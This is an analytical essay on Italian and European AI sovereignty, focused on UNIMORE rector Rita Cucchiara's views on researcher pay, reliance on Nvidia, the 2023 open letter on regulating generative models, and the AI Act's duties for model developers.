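Salaries are only part of the problem. Giannoli (2026), in *Sistema paradossale investe sui più bravi ma non sa tenerseli*, interviewed Riccardo Asti, a 40-year-old geologist who returned from France in 2022 for a job in Bologna paid for with EU recovery money. The money ran out in February 2026, and Asti expected to have to leave again. A higher salary on the same contract wouldn't have helped. Cucchiara mentioned economic stability abroad as well as pay in her 2023 memorandum, and at Forum PA she asked for conditions that would keep young researchers in Italy and bring back those who had left.

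As rector of UNIMORE, Cucchiara has some power to improve researchers' pay and job prospects. Her strategic plan for the university, *Cosa faremo assieme*, promises more doctoral grants and a "great economic effort" for PhD candidates. It reports that recovery money paid for 12,000 new researchers in Italy, about 230 of them at UNIMORE. The university had 81 people on one common type of fixed-term research contract in 2025, and expects to create 24 tenure-track posts for such researchers in 2026–2027. About 200 professors and researchers will retire between 2025 and 2031, which could open up more posts, but only if state funding lets the university replace them. Cucchiara can top up doctoral grants, but national rules set the salaries of professors and permanent researchers, so she can only lobby to change those.

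### Dependence on Nvidia

Better-paid researchers would still be working on American chips, because Leonardo and LISA both run on Nvidia GPUs. That is an obvious objection to calling either system an instrument of sovereignty. Nvidia can raise its prices or serve bigger customers first, and the US government can restrict exports. A January 2025 US rule would have capped AI chip sales to some EU countries, though not Italy, but the Trump administration dropped it in May. Chips that Cineca has already installed would keep working, but a supercomputer stays competitive for only about five years, so Italy has to keep buying from the same supplier.

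The rest of Europe is in the same position. Adnkronos' *35 nuovi supercomputer NVIDIA AI per l'Europa* (2026) reports that AI Factories across the continent are adopting Nvidia's latest two generations of chips.

Cucchiara doesn't appear to have answered this objection directly. She came closest in a statement from the time of the 2020 agreement, published on Nvidia's blog, which said that building AI systems with the company's expertise would help Italy hold a leading place in teaching, research and business use of AI. She treated Nvidia as a source of know-how and didn't mention the risk of relying on it. UNIMORE did sign an agreement with AMD when the Modena centre opened, but it covers joint research on robotics and autonomous driving, and AMD is also American.

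Local control of data and access is arguably a partial form of sovereignty. Cineca decides who uses Leonardo, and UNIMORE decides who uses the servers in Modena. UNIMORE's medical researchers can train a model on patients' scans without sending the scans to a foreign cloud company or relying on an account that the company could suspend. At the opening in Modena, the region's president, Michele de Pascale, said that AI in healthcare must be under public control, and public servers make that easier. Local control protects Italy if a supplier cuts off a service, but Italy still needs suppliers willing to sell it new machines.

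Ubertini takes a similar view. He said in his April talk that Italy can't settle for being a "taker" of technology, and he described European AI cloud providers as a guarantee of real independence. Like Cucchiara, he thinks Italians are especially good at adapting powerful technology to particular industries.

Italian firms can also earn money and gain skills from work around the chips, such as building supercomputers. E4 Computer Engineering, an Italian company, won the contract to build Luxembourg's AI supercomputer (Adnkronos, *E4 Computer Engineering realizzerà il supercomputer europeo MeluXina-AI*, 2026). It will use Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bologna has some European hardware, such as the quantum computer from the Finnish company IQM that Cineca inaugurated in June (Aliperto, *Supercomputer, si allarga l'ecosistema integrato di Leonardo*, 2026), but quantum computers can't train language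 models.

### Who will control the new data centres?

The Italian government has declared seven large data-centre programmes to be of strategic national interest, which gives them a fast-track procedure. Together they are worth more than €25 billion, according to Decode39's *AI data centres*. That is almost sixty times as much as the IT4LIA project. Most of the money is foreign. The American company Equinix plans to spend €4 billion around Milan, and a company backed by Singapore's Kuok Group plans to spend €5.3 billion south of the city. Energy Vault, Vantage, EdgeConneX and Amazon Web Services are behind four more of the programmes.

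Techbau, an engineering and construction group, is the only Italian developer among the seven. It is turning an old power station in Piedmont into a €4 billion campus. So Italian companies will control at most about a sixth of the investment, and perhaps less of the computing, because campuses of this size usually rent space to big cloud companies that bring their own servers.

The government controls permits and can speed up approvals, so it could ask investors in return to reserve some capacity for universities and public bodies at a fixed price. That would bring these projects closer to the shared infrastructure Cucchiara wants. It is unclear whether the government has asked for anything like this, and she doesn't appear to have commented on the projects.

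An AI Gigafactory, the EU's name for a much larger AI Factory, could give Italy more control. In September 2025, Cineca was working on a €3–4 billion one with EuroHPC and a private partner. In April 2026, Ubertini was still waiting for the EU's decision.

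## How does she propose to handle dependence on US and Chinese companies?

Cucchiara's answer to dependence on foreign technology includes shared computing, research funding and better conditions for researchers. In the April 2026 interview, she also justified this spending on geopolitical grounds, saying that relying on outside technology could weaken Europe while international relations are changing so fast. Her remarks are available only in a paraphrase by AImageLab, which includes no sums and no named country or company.

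Cucchiara addressed the subject earlier, in her own words, in a 2023 memorandum. She wrote that for a decade nobody had objected to leaving large IT companies to manage, and make money from, the digital transformation of knowledge, despite the risk of losing specific skills. For example, a manufacturer that lets a supplier run its systems for ten years may have nobody left who understands them. She doesn't appear to have written about another common worry, that a foreign company or government could cut off a service.

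At Forum PA in June 2026, Cucchiara suggested that the FAIR foundation could help, calling it a "possible point of reference" for universities, companies and finance once the EU recovery money has run out, according to Bologna 2000's *La Rettrice Unimore porta l’intelligenza artificiale dentro l’alleanza tra università, imprese* (2026). That would keep Italian research groups working together, but it wouldn't by itself replace any foreign supplier.

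The most detailed argument about foreign AI companies with her name on it is an open letter from 2023, which is about regulating them.

### The open letter of November 2023

On 26 November 2023, while EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act, Cucchiara and more than 200 other people signed the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*. The Italian associations for AI and for computer vision signed too, as did the FAIR foundation. So did two of the best-known AI researchers abroad, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It is unclear who drafted the text. The argument goes as follows:

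1. Generative models are useful in almost every field, but the technology is immature. Developers don't disclose what data they used, and the models make unpredictable errors that are hard to explain.
2. Most of these models come from large companies outside Europe.
3. Small and medium-sized European companies build products on them without any control over the model inside, so they can't guarantee that the product is robust, transparent or reliable.
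4. If the AI Act put no duties on the developers, the smaller companies would carry the whole responsibility for complying with it.
5. Voluntary codes and "model cards", the documents in which developers describe their models, are not enough, because nobody can punish a developer who ignores them.
6. Light but binding rules for the developers would therefore protect European industry.

The third premise is most true of closed models, since a company can at least test and fine-tune an open-weight one. The fourth is a good point about bargaining power, since a large bank may be able to get contractual guarantees from OpenAI, but a small ceramics firm has to accept the standard terms. The fifth is the weakest as written, because the signatories said experience had amply proved it but gave no example.

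Nearly all the signatories were academics. A few, such as Roberto Beneduci of the Italian cloud provider CoreTech, ran companies. The letter is therefore better evidence of what AI researchers thought would help small firms than of what small firms wanted.

It also addresses only part of the dependence problem. If OpenAI documented its models perfectly, an Italian company building on them would understand its supplier better and could share the legal burden, but it would still depend on OpenAI just as much.

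### The French, German and Italian position

The signatories asked the Italian government to "continue" working for clear rules on generative models. The wording was tactful, because about a week earlier Italy had joined France and Germany in opposing such rules. In a joint paper, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Developers of foundation models would have to follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, but would face no penalties at first. The EU could add penalties later if developers kept breaking the codes.

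The governments argued that the risk lies in how people use a model. The same model can suggest recipes or screen job applicants, and only the second use needs strict rules, so the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. They also feared that untested rules would hold back European developers such as France's Mistral, then only a few months old, and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Compliance costs take up a much larger share of a start-up's income than of Google's.

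The governments also opposed binding codes that applied only to the largest developers, which were mostly American. Such codes would have exempted European start-ups, but the governments thought customers would then trust the start-ups' models less.

This objection is serious for anyone who cares about sovereignty, because if regulation had stopped Mistral from catching up, Italian companies would now have better-documented American models but fewer European ones to switch to. President Macron similarly warned that December that Europe could end up regulating things it no longer produced.

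Both sides said they were protecting European industry, but the signatories were mainly thinking of companies that buy models, while the governments were mainly thinking of companies that make them. Cucchiara wants Italy to both buy and make models. When she signed, she presumably thought the rules could be light enough for European developers to bear, but she doesn't appear to have explained this in public. Another signatory, Roberto Navigli, had a direct interest in how strict the rules were, since he was already coordinating FAIR's project on Italian language models. He still wanted binding rules, and he later released Minerva.

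### What developers must do under the AI Act

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that was much closer to the letter than to the joint paper. The duties depend on the type of model:

| Type of general-purpose model | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Standard case | Keep technical documentation for regulators, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data |
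| Free and open-source licence, with public weights | Adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary of the training data |
| "Systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations | Everything in the standard case, even with an open licence, plus assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and attack |

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

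The three governments' idea of a code was kept as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral signed it in 2025, while Meta refused and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety. This supports the letter's fifth premise, because Meta still has to obey the law, whereas under a purely voluntary system it would have had no obligations.

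The burden on small European developers looks light. Training a model of Minerva-7B's size takes an estimated 10^23 operations, right at the level above which the Commission usually treats a language model as general-purpose. Even if Minerva counts as general-purpose, Navigli's group would have little left to do, because the model has an open licence and its training data is already online.

If Mistral trained Large 4 on Blackwell GPUs at 40% of their peak speed, the training took nearly 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold for the heaviest duties. A model of that scale would have been among the largest in the world in 2023, but Large 4 is well behind the best American models. The governments were right that fixed rules in this field quickly go out of date, though the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

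### Do the rules help smaller companies?

There doesn't yet appear to be good evidence either way, which is unsurprising. The Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months. More importantly, the letter was about small companies that have to comply with the AI Act themselves, and their strictest duties are for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment. A simplification package announced on 7 May 2026 included later deadlines for those duties, in December 2027 and in 2028, according to Gruppo 2003's *Ricerca e democrazia nell’epoca delle Big Tech* (2026), a dossier by an association of Italian scientists. Until then, few small companies will find out whether the documents they get from OpenAI or Google make compliance any cheaper.

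The law does help companies that adapt models, as UNIMORE's industrial partners do. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A manufacturer that trains a model on a few thousand of its technicians' answers will use far less than that.

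But the exemption for open licences works against the same companies. The developer of a freely licensed model below the systemic-risk threshold doesn't have to give any documentation to the companies that build on it. So a firm that follows Cucchiara's advice and adapts an open model may get less of the protection she signed for than a firm that rents a closed one. The exemption is still probably worth having, since without it some developers might stop releasing weights in Europe. A university laboratory could provide some of the missing information by testing popular open-weight models once and publishing the results for every local firm to use.

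### Research with Meta and Amazon, and training from OpenAI

Cucchiara has worked closely with the companies that those rules cover. According to her CV on UNIMORE's website, her co-authors have included researchers at Amazon in Berlin and London and at Meta's FAIR laboratories, which are unrelated to the Italian foundation of the same name. She has also organised international workshops with both companies and Nvidia.

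Good AI research would be hard to do without such contacts. Gruppo 2003 cites Stanford's AI Index, in which companies produced about 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 50% in 2015. Joint papers are public, and the Italian researchers who work on them learn methods they can use elsewhere. This cooperation reduces dependence on imported know-how, at least while the researchers stay in Italy, but they may leave. According to the same dossier, young and highly cited academics are the most likely to move to industry, and a joint project is a good way for a company to find them. Better pay would let Italy keep more of the knowledge its researchers gain from working with Meta and Amazon.

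UNIMORE's dealings with OpenAI are harder to reconcile with the aim of reducing dependence. On 8 July 2026, eleven weeks after AImageLab published her remark about not competing with OpenAI, the university hosted the company in Modena, together with the Italian rectors' conference (CRUI). According to the programme, Unimore's *GenAI and Agents* (2026), Cucchiara was due to open the day. OpenAI's staff would then train researchers to use its tools, and users at the university would show how they worked with Codex, its coding assistant. The day was to end with a closed one-hour session with OpenAI executives on the company's product plans. The university has put a lecture from the event online, Unimore's *Lectio Magistralis del Prof. Alberto Melloni* (2026), which confirms that it took place.

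Such a day is useful because researchers who avoid the best coding tools will get less done, and a rector who has heard a supplier's plans can buy more sensibly. But people are partly learning to use one company's product, and the more a laboratory relies on Codex, the more trouble it will have if OpenAI raises the price or closes the account. The university could limit this risk by making sure that important projects also run with an open-weight model on its own servers, but it is unclear whether it does.

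### The mission to China

In November 2025, her first month as rector, Cucchiara went to China with 19 other rectors and the research minister, Anna Maria Bernini, for a week of science events organised by the ministry. It was her first official trip abroad in the post. She chose to visit Zhejiang Sci-Tech University in Hangzhou, according to Unimore's *Professor Rita Cucchiara in the delegation of 20 Italian rectors*. The two universities discussed student exchanges, joint teaching and research on humanoid robots, applied AI, new materials and textile technology. She also toured the city's innovation districts and gave a talk on the responsibility and sustainability of generative systems at a forum for rectors.

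Hangzhou is home to DeepSeek, which makes open-weight language models, and to the robot maker Unitree. Unimore mentions both companies but doesn't say Cucchiara visited either. She said afterwards that talks with the Hangzhou university would continue in the coming months. It is unclear whether the talks have led to any joint research.

UNIMORE made a separate agreement with Beibu Gulf University in June 2026 for a joint programme leading to a bachelor's and then a master's degree, as Modena 2000 reported in *Unimore e Beibu Gulf University firmano l’accordo per il programma internazionale 4+1* (2026). It creates little technological dependence because it only concerns degrees, and it may bring students to UNIMORE.

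Cucchiara defended this kind of openness in *Innovare per tramandare*, her programme as rector for 2025–2031. She wrote that geopolitical tensions are straining international research, and that closed or peripheral university systems become less competitive. In support, she gave a citation score of 1.8 for Italian papers with foreign co-authors, where 1 is the world average for the field. The comparison figure is 1.15, apparently for papers with only Italian authors, though its label is garbled. The gap doesn't prove that foreign partners make research better, since strong groups also find it easier to attract them. Her programme particularly emphasises European partners.

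Contact with Chinese researchers could give Italy more experts who know how Chinese AI developers work. Italian companies need such experts because they will often choose a Chinese model when they want to adapt a strong open-weight one. Joint research on humanoid robots carries more risk, because armies can use the robots too and UNIMORE works with Italy's Military Academy in Modena. EU governments agreed in 2024 that universities should check foreign partnerships for such risks. Cucchiara doesn't appear to have said publicly how UNIMORE does this.

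### Her remedy and the Commission's

The European Commission presented a technological sovereignty strategy in 2026 to reduce the EU's reliance on American and Chinese technology. It covers AI, semiconductors, data centres and cloud services, according to *Europe, Big Tech, and technological sovereignty* (2026), an article from USI, the Italian-speaking university in Lugano. Cucchiara and the Commission both want more European infrastructure, but she puts more weight on researchers and what they know.

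Research and infrastructure don't guarantee that anyone will use European products. Antonio Carzaniga, a computer scientist at USI, pointed out that institutions choose the big technology companies because they offer services on an industrial scale at very competitive prices. He thought many of these services would be technically easy to replace if users were willing to change their habits. The 2024 strategy committee proposed steering public bodies towards Italian platforms, but Cucchiara doesn't appear to have argued for that under her own name.

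Gruppo 2003's proposals are close to hers but more complete. They include public computing, stable academic jobs and multi-year public investment, as well as open data and more transparency. The dossier also shows how far Europe is from matching American spending. The largest American cloud and AI companies were expected to invest $660–725 billion in 2026, around forty times the average yearly budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for all subjects. Even under a very generous version of Cucchiara's plan, Europe would still buy a lot from these companies for years.

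The dossier's proposal that Europeans negotiate jointly with the big suppliers is its cheapest idea and may be its most useful. A single university has little influence over OpenAI or Nvidia. CRUI, which helped to organise OpenAI's day in Modena, could bargain for all its members and ask for fixed prices, long notice before any service ends, and the right to take their data elsewhere.
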